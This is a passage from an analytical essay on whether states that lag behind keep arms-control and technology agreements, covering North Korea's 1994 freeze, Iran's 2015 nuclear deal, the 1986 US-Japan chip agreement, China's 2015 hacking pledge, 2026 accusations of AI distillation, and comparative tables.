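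That bomb used plutonium, not uranium. The United States discovered the secret uranium programme in time, when it was still years from producing anything useful, but its response made things worse. The response removed North Korea's main reason to leave the plutonium alone, and the United States, which was preparing to invade Iraq, had no other means ready to keep it frozen. Iklé had worried that the injured state would do too little after detecting a violation, but here the United States chose a penalty that removed the restraint on the more dangerous programme.

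The freeze still had a lasting effect, because the two large reactors decayed during its eight years and North Korea never finished them. KEDO cancelled the replacement reactors in 2006. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Allies End North Korea Reactor Project*, Washington had repeatedly pressed for the cancellation while South Korea resisted it.

### Did North Korea ever intend to comply?

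President Bush said in March 2003 that the United States had honoured its side of the 1994 deal while North Korea was enriching uranium, according to a statement quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*. The opposite view is that North Korea would have complied if the United States had kept its promises, and that it turned to uranium because it never got the reactors or normal relations.

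The start date of the uranium work fits both views. North Korea began it before Bush took office and before the 2003 target date for the reactors, so neither his hostility nor the missed deadline can be the original cause. But by then the oil had been arriving irregularly for several years, and relations with the United States had barely improved.

North Korea's treatment of its plutonium plants is better evidence. The government left enough plutonium for five bombs under seal for eight years and let two large reactors fall apart, which it would not have done if it had simply wanted a bomb as soon as possible. But it also bought centrifuges in secret and kept refusing to explain what it had done before 1992, so it did not mean to give up nuclear weapons either. North Korea was probably hedging. It kept the promises that inspectors could check, took the oil, and developed another route to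 a bomb where they could not look.

Faster American delivery might have made this second option less attractive, but it is less likely to have stopped North Korea from pursuing it, because North Korea had concealed plutonium before the United States owed it anything. North Korea's internal records might settle the question, but they remain closed.

### What Iran accepted in 2015

Iran reached its deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China in July 2015. It took effect on 16 January 2016. The UN Security Council endorsed it, but President Obama did not submit it to the Senate as a treaty, which made it easier for a later president to leave.

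The 2015 deal limited how far Iran could enrich uranium, how much enriched uranium it could keep and how many centrifuges it could use. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, which is about 0.7 per cent in natural uranium. Many power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons usually need about 90. The right-hand column below comes from the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report Confirms Iran's Compliance with the JCPOA*, which summarises what inspectors found just after the United States left the deal.

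| | Before the deal | Limit | May 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest level of enrichment | 20%, until early 2014 | 3.67% | 3.67% |
| Stockpile of enriched uranium | about 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 123.9 kg |
| IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz, the main plant | about 15,400 | 5,060 | no more than 5,060 |

The 300-kilogram limit is for uranium hexafluoride gas, and that amount contains about 203 kilograms of uranium. The IAEA's figure of 123.9 kilograms counts only the uranium, so Iran was at about three-fifths of the limit.

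These limits were meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. American officials said the deal increased it from two or three months to about a year. A rough calculation is consistent with the second figure. Producing that much from natural uranium takes about 5,400 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. An IR-1, Iran's basic centrifuge, does roughly 0.9 units a year, so 5,060 of them do about 4,550 a year and would need 14 months. Iran could save two or three months by starting from its permitted stockpile, because enriching uranium to 3.67 per cent takes more than two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Building a bomb from the material would take additional time.

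The monitoring was much broader than at Yongbyon. Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, and inspectors also watched its uranium mines and mills and the workshops that made centrifuge parts. To run a secret enrichment plant, Iran would also have needed secret supplies of uranium and centrifuges. But the limits were temporary, with the cap on centrifuges due to last ten years and the caps on enrichment and stockpile fifteen.

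### From compliance to open breach

IAEA inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. The exceptions concerned heavy water, which some reactors use as a coolant. Iran could stockpile no more than 130 tonnes of it. The Jordan Times reported that Iran had twice "inched over" this limit and called the breaches relatively minor. Both happened in 2016, and each exceeded the limit by less than a tonne.

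The Institute for Science and International Security, an American group that was often critical of the deal, thought the accounting was too generous. It argued in 2017 that Iran might still own 11 tonnes of heavy water stored in Oman, and that this water ought to count towards the limit. It also complained that the IAEA claimed to be monitoring the deal's ban on weapons design work but did not say which sites or equipment it had checked. The second objection is more serious, because a state could do such work in an ordinary laboratory or on a computer.

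President Trump left the deal on 8 May 2018. He objected that its limits would expire, that it did not cover Iran's missiles, and that Iran had lied about its earlier weapons work. He then reimposed American sanctions, and Iran's oil exports collapsed. Iran stayed within the limits for another year. Asia Times reported that in late May 2019 Iran had 174.1 kilograms of enriched uranium and 125.2 tonnes of heavy water, both under the caps.

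Earlier that month Iran had announced that it would stop observing some of its commitments. It then broke the limits in stages about 60 days apart. It exceeded the stockpile cap at the start of July 2019 and the 3.67 per cent enrichment limit a week later. In September it dropped the restrictions on developing better centrifuges, and in November it resumed enrichment at its underground plant at Fordow. In January 2020 it said it would no longer accept any limit on the number of centrifuges. By June 2020, according to JNS, the IAEA had found Iran in breach of all the deal's restrictions.

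Iran announced each of these steps beforehand and said it would reverse them if it received the promised economic benefits. It was openly withdrawing from parts of the deal rather than cheating on it. Iran was putting pressure on the European governments that had stayed in the deal, which secret breaches would not have done.

Iran went much further after unidentified attackers, widely assumed to be Israeli agents, killed its leading nuclear weapons scientist in November 2020. It began enriching uranium to 20 per cent in January 2021 and to 60 per cent that April, days after an explosion at Natanz. Talks on restoring the deal failed in 2022. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran's breakout time had fallen from about 12 months to about 12 days.

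### Who ended the Iran deal?

The order of events supports the view that the American exit ended Iran's compliance. The exit in May 2018 gave Iran a very good excuse to break the limits, but Iran waited almost 14 months to do so. There is no public evidence that it ran a secret enrichment plant while the deal was in force. As late as March 2025, American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

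The exit also changed Iran's incentives in a way the model predicts. While the deal worked, Iran stood to lose sanctions relief if it broke the limits. Once the United States had reimposed the sanctions anyway, it could not use them again as a punishment, so L fell sharply.

The case for Iranian bad faith is stronger outside the numerical limits. In January 2018 Israeli agents stole a large archive from a Tehran warehouse. It included weapons designs from before 2004, and Iran had kept it through the negotiations. Iran also failed to declare the old sites where inspectors later found traces of uranium. This breached its ordinary inspection duties even while it kept to the 2015 limits. A government that had given up the idea of a bomb for good would have had less reason to preserve the files, though it might still have feared the consequences of handing them over.

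Iran may also have been waiting for the limits to expire, as those who think it never meant to comply argue, but keeping an agreement until it expires is still compliance, and nobody can now observe what Iran would have done afterwards. The United States left the deal 28 months after it took effect. North Korea seems to have started its uranium work more than 28 months into its own agreement, so Iran's clean record on enrichment is less impressive than it first appears. Better monitoring probably also contributed to that record, since inspectors in Iran could follow the uranium from the mine, while those in North Korea saw only one complex.

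### After the strikes

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent when Israel attacked in June 2025. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that this would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The Israeli and American strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's enrichment plants. Later that month, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a new law, citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

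UN sanctions returned in September 2025. The negotiators of the 2015 deal knew that Russia or China might veto any punishment of Iran, so they arranged for a veto to restore sanctions instead of blocking them. If a member of the deal complained of serious non-performance, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, shortly before their right to do so expired. As intended, Russia and China could not stop it, but it did not bring Iran back into compliance, because the United States had already imposed harsher sanctions of its own and had bombed Iran's plants.

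The United States and Israel began a second war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The heaviest fighting wound down in April, but talks on new nuclear limits made little progress. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger against. In *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Arms Control Association expects the Council to do nothing, since Russia and China can again use their vetoes to block action.

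By November 2026 inspectors still did not know where the 440.9 kilograms were, or how much had survived. They had visited the Bushehr power station in September but had not been able to visit the bombed enrichment sites. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the IAEA told its members it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, had said in October that he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged plants. Iran might now follow North Korea out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members of parliament have drafted bills to leave it, and a senior member said on 23 November that parliament would pass them quickly once the state decided to leave, according to TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*.

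Iran says it will not admit inspectors to the damaged sites while it remains under threat of attack. It has some reason to refuse. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that military action followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months, and that the United States has offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work. If inspectors found the uranium, their findings would also show Iran's enemies where to strike. But a government secretly making a bomb would refuse inspectors too, so the refusal alone does not show whether Iran is protecting its uranium from attack or hiding a weapons programme.

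## Agreements on commercial technology: chips in 1986 and cyber theft in 2015

North Korea and Iran owned the nuclear plants that their deals limited, so each government could comply by ordering its own employees to stop work. Private companies make most computer chips and AI models, so a government that signs an agreement about these products has to make the companies comply, even when they would earn more by ignoring it. Japan faced this problem after signing a 1986 chip agreement with the United States. China may have faced it too after promising in 2015 not to steal American trade secrets by hacking.

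Japan was ahead, and the chip agreement did not limit what its firms could invent, so the agreement was not a freeze. Irwin (1996), in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*, reports that the American share of the world market for DRAMs, the standard memory chips in computers, fell from 70 to 20 per cent between 1978 and 1986, while Japan's rose from under 30 to about 75. The agreement therefore tests how a rising rival behaves when the country it has overtaken demands limits.

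### What Japan agreed to

American chip makers complained that Japanese firms were dumping chips, which means selling them abroad at unfairly low prices, and that Japanese customers would not buy foreign chips. Irwin doubts the dumping complaint, because Japanese firms were also losing money in the slump of 1985. Japan gave in and signed the agreement on 2 September 1986, when American anti-dumping duties were about to take effect and the United States was threatening further sanctions.

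GATT, which set world trade rules at the time, circulated the text of the 1986 chip agreement as *Arrangement Concerning Trade in Semiconductor Products* (1986). Japan's trade ministry, MITI, would monitor the costs and export prices of Japanese chips and prevent firms from selling them in the United States below a fair price, which the US Commerce Department calculated for each company every quarter. American firms also wanted to end cheap Japanese sales in other countries, where they competed for the same customers. Japan promised only to monitor prices there "as appropriate", without specifying what it would do if they were too low.

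The two governments put the most sensitive term in a secret letter, *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986). In it, Japan recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign firms would win slightly more than 20 per cent of the Japanese market within five years, and said this could be achieved. Their share was then about 8.5 per cent. The United States later treated the letter as a commitment, but Japan denied that it was one.

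### Companies that ignored the agreement

MITI tried to raise export prices by pressing firms to produce and export less. It could not legally force them to cut production, although it could delay an uncooperative firm's export licences. Each firm stood to gain if its competitors cut production and it did not. Irwin adds that the Japanese industry felt MITI had abandoned it in the negotiations.

American companies also undermined the agreement. Texas Instruments' Japanese subsidiary was reportedly one of the firms least willing to cut production. Motorola bought unpackaged chips from Toshiba, assembled them in Malaysia and imported them under its own name, which avoided the anti-dumping duties. There were also stories of traders buying chips cheaply in Asia, flying them to Canada or Mexico and smuggling them across the American border. If 25,000 chips fit in the boot of a car and each sold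 for $2 more in the United States, one trip would earn about $50,000.

The basic model of cheating helps explain why a firm may evade an agreement that its government wants to keep. Suppose a firm gains 1 by evading the agreement, and the country loses 10 if the other side catches the firm in time. A government that weighs both the gain and the loss will want the firm to comply once the chance of timely detection exceeds 1/11, or 9 per cent. But if the firm bears only a twentieth of the country's loss, or 0.5, it will not comply until the chance exceeds 67 per cent. A government can lower the firm's threshold to its own by punishing the firm, but MITI had little power to do so.

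### The tariffs of 1987

In March 1987 the CIA reportedly lured agents of Oki Electric, a Japanese chip maker, into selling chips in Hong Kong below the American price floor. American officials then showed the invoices to Japanese negotiators. On 27 March President Reagan announced tariffs in response to Japan's "inability to enforce" the agreement (Reagan Library, 1987). His *Determination Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (Reagan Library, 1987), issued on 17 April, found that Japan had not implemented or enforced major provisions. It imposed 100 per cent tariffs on up to $300 million of Japanese goods, about $135 million for dumping in other countries and $165 million for the lack of progress in foreign sales in Japan.

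The American finding was harsher than the text justified. Outside the United States, the agreement explicitly required only monitoring. It also called for a "gradual and steady" improvement in foreign sales over five years, and less than eight months had passed. Japanese companies were selling below the price floor and their government had failed to stop them, but the government was not cheating, because it was not secretly doing what it had promised not to do.

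American officials put the tariffs on computers, televisions and power tools to hit the main chip producers, such as NEC, Toshiba and Hitachi, which now bore much of the penalty themselves. Irwin mentions reports that MITI was secretly pleased, because the tariffs showed the firms that they should follow its instructions. Reagan lifted $51 million of the sanctions in June. In November he suspended another $84 million because the dumping in other countries had stopped (Reagan Library, 1987). The remaining $165 million stayed in place until the two governments renewed the agreement in 1991.

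Compliance also turned out to be profitable. The production cuts raised prices, and by one estimate Japanese firms made $1.2 billion in 1988 on a single type of memory chip. American computer makers had to pay those prices, and their opposition ended the price controls in 1991. The new text kept the target for foreign sales but described it as "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor". Foreign firms reached 20.2 per cent of the Japanese market at the end of 1992. Irwin thinks this was probably due to pressure from MITI and to American firms' greater presence in Japan.

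The agreement did not restore the American position in memory chips. The American producers that had left the DRAM market did not return, and higher prices helped South Korean firms, which the agreement did not cover, enter it faster. The American industry recovered mainly by making other chips, such as microprocessors. Japan had accepted limits that left its firms free to improve their products and gave them more money to do so. Japan would have had much more reason to resist a limit on the technology itself.

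### The pledge against stealing trade secrets

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal intellectual property for economic advantage, or "knowingly support" others who did. The terms were the same for both countries, but the United States said it already did not steal secrets for its companies, so the pledge mainly restrained China. China was behind in many of the technologies its hackers targeted, and a stolen design could save years of research.

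The hacking pledge was at most a partial freeze. It did not limit how far China's technology could advance, and it barred only one way of catching up. China could still do its own research, buy foreign companies, license their technology and hire their engineers.

The pledge did not provide for inspections. It left both governments free to spy for national security, so whether an intrusion broke the pledge depended on what the hackers' employers did with the data. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, describes a group that collected files on navigation software from an American technology company between August 2015 and March 2016. FireEye notes that navigation technology can serve military and commercial purposes equally well.

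China made the promise under pressure. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking, and in April 2015 Obama had authorised sanctions for serious cyber attacks, including the theft of trade secrets. A week before Xi's visit, Obama said his government was preparing measures that would put "significant strains" on the relationship if the problem continued. In the model's terms, the United States had raised L before the agreement was made.

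### What FireEye counted

FireEye reviewed the activity of 72 groups that it believed were based in China or supported Chinese interests. It identified 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* reports more than 70 intrusions in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. FireEye's chart shows the intrusions active in each month, so one that lasted several months can appear more than once.

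FireEye found that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and concluded that the pledge was only one part of a longer change. Nearly half of the fall had happened by July 2015, but the number then fell faster, by about 35 in ten months compared with about 30 in the previous fifteen. The pledge may therefore have accelerated a decline that it did not start. Part of this acceleration may be an illusion, because companies often took months to notice an intruder, so FireEye's figures, published in June 2016, would have missed some of the most recent cases.

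Many American experts thought at the time that China was keeping its word, a view that Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) attributes to security executives and government advisers. But FireEye also saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan after September 2015. It could not tell how closely the Chinese government directed each of the 72 groups, which included soldiers, officials, contractors, patriotic hackers and criminals. This made the word "knowingly" important, because China could say it had not known what a contractor was doing.

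### The accusations of 2018

In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the NSA, said that China was violating the pledge. On 20 December the United States charged two Chinese men, whom it described as members of a hacking group called APT10, with stealing from more than 45 technology companies. It said they had also broken into firms that manage other companies' networks. The indictment covered 2006 to 2018 and linked the men to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said the hacking broke China's 2015 pledge. China denied the accusation, and no court has tested the evidence at trial.

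An October 2018 indictment is much weaker evidence of a breach. It accused Chinese intelligence officers and their hackers of stealing jet engine designs, but the conduct it described ended in May 2015, four months before the pledge.

These accusations fit three explanations of the earlier decline. One is that China complied for a time, at least partly. If so, its hackers should have turned to other targets, and some did. NDTV quotes a researcher at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, who saw a flurry of new spying on Russian government agencies and technology firms from late 2015. A group that had been attacking the American energy sector appeared to have stopped.

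Better concealment could also explain the decline in FireEye's count. FireEye found that one group had replaced its tools after researchers exposed them, and that some of the new tools were harder to detect. But another group kept using the same tools against chemical companies until June 2016, and FireEye saw no coordinated change across the groups. The APT10 indictment suggests that concealment explains some of the decline, because the alleged thefts continued while the count was falling.

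The decline may also have come from Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces. He cracked down on officers who used state resources for their own purposes, and at the end of 2015 he put military hackers under a new Strategic Support Force. The United States charged military officers in 2014 and men linked to civilian intelligence in December 2018, which is consistent with China having moved commercial hacking from the army to the Ministry of State Security.

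American pressure and Xi's reforms best explain a decline that began in 2014, and some temporary compliance probably added to it. If the 2018 charges are true, the restraint did not last. The public evidence is too thin to say how much each cause contributed.

### Training AI on a rival's outputs

On 8 September 2026 the United States accused Chinese companies of copying American AI models by a different method, distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these firms have extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, since at least late 2024. They also say the firms broke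 the American companies' terms of use, "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a weaker charge than saying the government ordered or funded the copying.

China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and without legal basis. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports the ministry's argument that distillation is common practice and that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. It also accused the United States of double standards, with some justification. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models* notes that Elon Musk had admitted in court to training his company's models on OpenAI's outputs. Moonshot has denied that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could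 delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

No agreement between the United States and China clearly covers distillation. The terms of use are contracts between a company and its customers and do not bind the Chinese state. The 2015 pledge comes closest, but to invoke it the United States would have to show that copying outputs is theft of intellectual property and that the Chinese government did it or knowingly supported it.

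Both points are in dispute. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, says that distillation is not illegal. The review found that the Chinese government encourages the technique to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, which is not the same as supporting theft. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the newer AI dialogue between the two governments concentrates on testing models and reporting serious incidents. George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, thinks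 future meetings could take up distillation.

The Chinese firms may have broken contracts, and perhaps laws, but on the public evidence China has not cheated on an agreement. The United States has so far responded on its own. American companies have tried to block the copying, and in November the government restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation would affect some Chinese firms sooner, because it disrupts the training they use for smaller updates. He expects the computing restrictions to do more to slow their next flagship models.

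Distillation is better suited to catching up than to overtaking. The Reuters review says distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the Chinese distil American models and "can never get ahead of us". Bessent was boasting, and Chinese firms also do their own research. But a follower that wants only to narrow the gap can learn from the leader's models as long as the leader sells access to them.

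## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below lists all the cases. Years to the first violation run from the year of signature. Years to detection run from the violation until the other side had good evidence of it or made a public accusation. Most figures are approximate because secret programmes rarely have a clear starting date.

| Agreement | Terms | Form | Verification | What the follower did | Years to first violation | Years to detection | Response |
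|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Versailles, 1919 | Imposed | One-sided ban | Inspectors until 1927 | Cheated, left openly in 1935 | 0 | About 5 | Early threats, then complaints |
| Japan, naval treaties, 1922 and 1930 | Negotiated | Ratio | Declarations | Kept battleship limits, lied about cruiser weights, left with notice | About 6 | Suspected in the 1930s, proved after the war | None |
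| Germany, naval agreement, 1935 | Negotiated | Ratio | Declarations | Kept the ratio, lied about ship sizes, left in 1939 | About 1 | About 6 | None |
| Soviet Union, Baruch Plan, 1946 | Offered | Halt, in stages | International inspectors | Refused | – | – | None |
| Soviet Union, test moratorium, 1958 | Parallel promises | Halt | Foreign sensors | Prepared in secret, resumed openly in 1961 | – | – | US resumed testing |
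| France and China, test ban, 1963 | Offered | Partial halt | Foreign sensors | Refused | – | – | None |
| Non-nuclear states, Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | Negotiated | One-sided ban | Inspectors at declared sites | Six to ten of about 185 cheated | Varied (Iraq: about 12) | Varied (Iraq: about 10) | From incentives to bombing |
| Soviet Union, germ weapons, 1972 | Negotiated | Equal ban | None | Cheated throughout | 0 | 7 (suspicion) to 17 (defector) | Private protests |
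| Soviet Union, missile agreements, 1972 | Negotiated | Caps | Satellites | Kept the main limits, built one illegal radar | 11 at most | Found during construction | Almost 7 years of pressure |
| Russia, intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Negotiated | Equal ban | Inspectors until 2001 | Built a banned missile in secret | About 20 | 5 to 8 | Complaints, then US exit |
| North Korea, 1994 | Negotiated | Halt | Inspectors at the frozen plants | Kept the halt, bought centrifuges in secret, left in 2003 | 2 to 5 | 3 to 6 | US-led group cut off oil |
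| China, test ban, 1996 | Negotiated | Halt | Sensors | Allegedly ran small tests | 24 or fewer, if true | About 6 | Public accusation |
| Iran, 2015 | Negotiated | Caps | Inspectors from mine to centrifuge | Kept the caps, then broke them openly | 4 | At once | US sanctions already in force |
| Japan, computer chips, 1986 | Negotiated under threat | Price floor, not a freeze | Company data | Firms undercut the floor | Under 1 | Under 1 | Tariffs |
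| China, trade secrets, 2015 | Negotiated under threat | Ban on one method | None | Allegedly kept hacking | Under 3, if true | About 3 | Criminal charges |

When a government is known to have tried to hide a violation, the other side usually took at least three years to find good evidence of it. The Krasnoyarsk radar is an exception because it was too big to hide. Followers openly left or broke six of these agreements, and they had cheated first on four of the six.

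### Four comparisons

If second place were enough to make a state cheat, followers in similar positions would behave alike, and states under equal limits would mostly comply. Four pairs of cases provide a rough test. The two cases in each pair differ mainly in one respect, though they also differ in others.

Germany and Japan were both behind between the wars, and both later fought the countries that had limited them. The Allies dictated Germany's terms, while Japan negotiated and got a ban on Pacific fortifications in return. Germany immediately began cheating on many clauses, but Japan kept to the most expensive limits for fourteen years. Inspection cannot explain the difference, because hundreds of inspectors worked in Germany and none in Japan.

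Older cases also suggest that defeated states throw off dictated limits when they can. Sparta let Athens keep 12 warships in 404 BC, but nine years later Athens joined Sparta's enemies and soon had 40 (Barry Strauss, Hoover Institution, 2015). Napoleon restricted Prussia to an army of 42,000 men in 1808, but five years later 75,000 Prussians fought against him at Leipzig (Codevilla, Mead and colleagues, *Strategika Issue 26*, 2015). But Versailles also took far more from Germany than the Washington Treaty took from Japan, which kept the world's third-largest navy. Comparing the two treaties therefore cannot separate the effect of dictated terms from the effect of harsh ones.

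The same Soviet leaders broke the germ weapons treaty and kept the main missile limits, so the Soviet Union's overall rank cannot explain the difference. Satellites explain only part of the missile record, because the negotiators had chosen to limit things that satellites could count. Angelo Codevilla, who once worked for the Senate Intelligence Committee, complains that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, agreed to count launchers because they were easy to verify, not because they mattered most. He says the Soviet Union then filled its permitted launchers with missiles four to ten times better at destroying hardened targets than its previous best. Codevilla fiercely criticized the agreement and his figures may be too high, but a state can easily keep a limit that does not cover what it most wants to build.

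North Korea pursued uranium enrichment where inspectors could not look, while nobody has shown that Iran enriched in secret under closer monitoring. The two deals also differed in other ways, including how long they lasted, so a comparison within North Korea is cleaner. The same leaders, with the same grievances, kept the plutonium freeze but cheated on uranium. Japan similarly lied about cruiser weights, which others could not check, while keeping to the verifiable battleship limits.

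These comparisons within one government are the best evidence here that followers cheat where the other side cannot see. They still leave some doubt about the reason, because the United States had come close to bombing North Korea's plutonium plants. North Korea therefore had more to lose by restarting them, as well as a greater chance of being caught.

Russia and Italy both cheated. Russia's limits formally matched those of the United States, and Italy's matched those of France, but in practice both were behind other countries. Italy's quota was a third of Britain's. Russia worried about countries that had not signed the INF Treaty, as Eric Edelman, a former American under secretary of defence, describes in a 2021 paper for CSBA, a Washington research institute. In 2007 the Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted intermediate-range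 missiles in the south and east to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. By 2020 the Pentagon credited China with more than 1,250 ground-launched missiles in the range that the treaty banned.

This explanation is not entirely convincing. Ivanov said Russia would not deploy such missiles in the west, but it has reportedly fired them at Ukraine. Russia could also have left the treaty. When Ivanov complained in 2005, Donald Rumsfeld, then the American defence secretary, joked that the United States would follow if Russia left first. Gates later refused to give up the treaty, and an attempt to extend it to other countries failed. Russia seems to have preferred building a missile in secret to taking the blame for ending the treaty.

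Some followers also seem to have preferred an agreement to an open race, at least at first. Russia objected when the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, and Iran kept to the limits in its nuclear deal for more than a year after the United States left it.

Being behind gives a state a motive to cheat, but it explains little of the variation in these cases. What the other side could see is a better guide to where followers cheated. Their aims also mattered, since France complied with most of the limits that Italy broke. These conclusions are a matter of judgement because there are so few governments to compare.

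### What cheating achieved

No follower in these cases overtook the leader in overall military strength while its programme was still secret, but cheats twice got ahead in the banned weapon. The Soviet Union had a huge germ weapons programme after the United States had given up its own, and Russia had several battalions of a type of missile that the United States did not have. Both agreements banned the weapon for all parties, so a cheat took the lead as soon as it had any of the banned weapons. Under a ratio or a one-sided ban, the leader keeps its weapons, so a cheat must secretly build many more to overtake it.

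The large gains came after followers left or broke the agreements openly.

| Follower | What it gained in secret | What it gained after open exit or breach |
|---|---|---|
| Germany (army) | About 7,000 men trained beyond the limit in 1929 | A planned army of 500,000 |
| Japan (navy) | About 12,000 extra tons of heavy cruisers | The *Yamato*, 29,000 tons over the old limit for one battleship |
| North Korea | Centrifuges, but no known bomb | A plutonium bomb in less than four years |
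| Iran | No known secret enrichment during the deal | 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% |

Secret work often helped states more by preparing them to build or test openly later than by producing weapons in secret. Germany had submarine parts ready before its 1935 agreement with Britain made them legal, and the Soviet Union prepared its 1961 nuclear tests during the moratorium. In such cases, the leading state needed to worry about how much time the secret work would save its rival once the rival began building or testing openly.

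Cheats, such as Russia under the INF Treaty, also gained time during which the other side kept its promises. Dodge reports that Russia expanded its banned activities even after the United States published its findings. She argues that governments are slow to act because they have invested in the treaties they signed, and her best example is the *Bismarck*. Thomas Phillips, a British naval planner who had helped negotiate the 1935 agreement, said that Britain's main safeguard against false tonnage figures "lies in the good faith of the signatories". The Admiralty at first rejected its own intelligence service's estimate of the ship's size. It fully accepted the truth only after the Soviet navy sent its own estimate, seventeen months after the *Bismarck* sank.

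Dodge puts the cruiser *Admiral Hipper* almost 45 per cent over its declared weight, but the German surface fleet as a whole remained small.

Cheating could also provoke a military attack. Other countries bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, and none of the three is known to have built a bomb.

### Lippert's study of European agreements

*Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* (Lippert, 2024) compares agreements on conventional weapons more systematically. It covers 22 agreements between rivals, from the peace treaties of 1919 to the Minsk agreements on Ukraine.

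Lippert scored each agreement's success between 0 and 1. He also scored four conditions: whether an outside state or international body helped to run the agreement, which he calls delegation; whether the agreement capped national forces; whether it demilitarised a particular area; and whether it involved rival great powers. He then used qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions that usually accompany an outcome. The method can be used with a few dozen cases or fewer, and it can account for conditions that matter only when others are present.

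Thirteen agreements counted as full successes, four as failures and five as something in between. No single condition was necessary for success or for failure. Three combinations of conditions accompanied success, and together they covered about half of the successes. Two of these combinations included outside help and no rivalry between great powers, as in Cyprus and Northern Ireland. The third covered four interwar agreements on particular places, such as Spitsbergen and the Turkish Straits, which lasted even though great powers were involved and outside bodies had little or no role.

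Agreements in which rivals capped each other's forces without outside help or a demilitarised area usually failed. This combination of conditions looks most like a freeze between great powers, and four agreements fit it. The London naval treaties and the Anglo-German agreement each scored 0 for success, the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe scored 0.4, and the INF Treaty scored 0.6. Their failure scores (1 minus the success score) average 0.75, which matches the figure Lippert reports for the combination's consistency, meaning how reliably it accompanies failure.

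Four agreements are weak evidence for a general rule, and the two that failed completely did so in the years before the Second World War. Lippert scored agreements by how long they lasted and whether their parties went to war, not by whether the parties obeyed them. The INF Treaty therefore scored fairly well even though Russia spent years building a banned missile, while the London treaties scored zero even though Japan largely kept to the permitted numbers of large ships.

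The peace settlements after the two world wars both had all four conditions, but the first scored 0.4 and the second 1, so the conditions leave out important factors. Dictated limits need not end as Versailles did. The later settlement also did not depend on strict compliance. Hungary's 1947 peace treaty limited its army to 65,000 men, but by the early 1950s the army was more than twice that size. Lippert thinks many factors kept the peace after 1945, including a widespread aversion to another major war. The Allies had also occupied Germany, and they later brought its western part into NATO.

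Freezes appear to be the usual form of arms control. In another chapter of the thesis, *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, Lippert (2025) reports that only seven of 29 European agreements since 1918 changed the existing balance or battle lines. The others generally preserved the stronger side's advantage. It is therefore difficult to assemble a comparison group of agreements that let the weaker side catch up.

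Lippert lists ten of the 29 as still in force. Eight of these demilitarise a particular place or keep opposing forces apart. Only two cap national forces, a 1996 agreement in the Balkans and the 1990 settlement that allowed Germany to reunify and limited its armed forces to 370,000. Germany has kept to this one-sided limit for more than 30 years, but it has not wanted forces close to that size.

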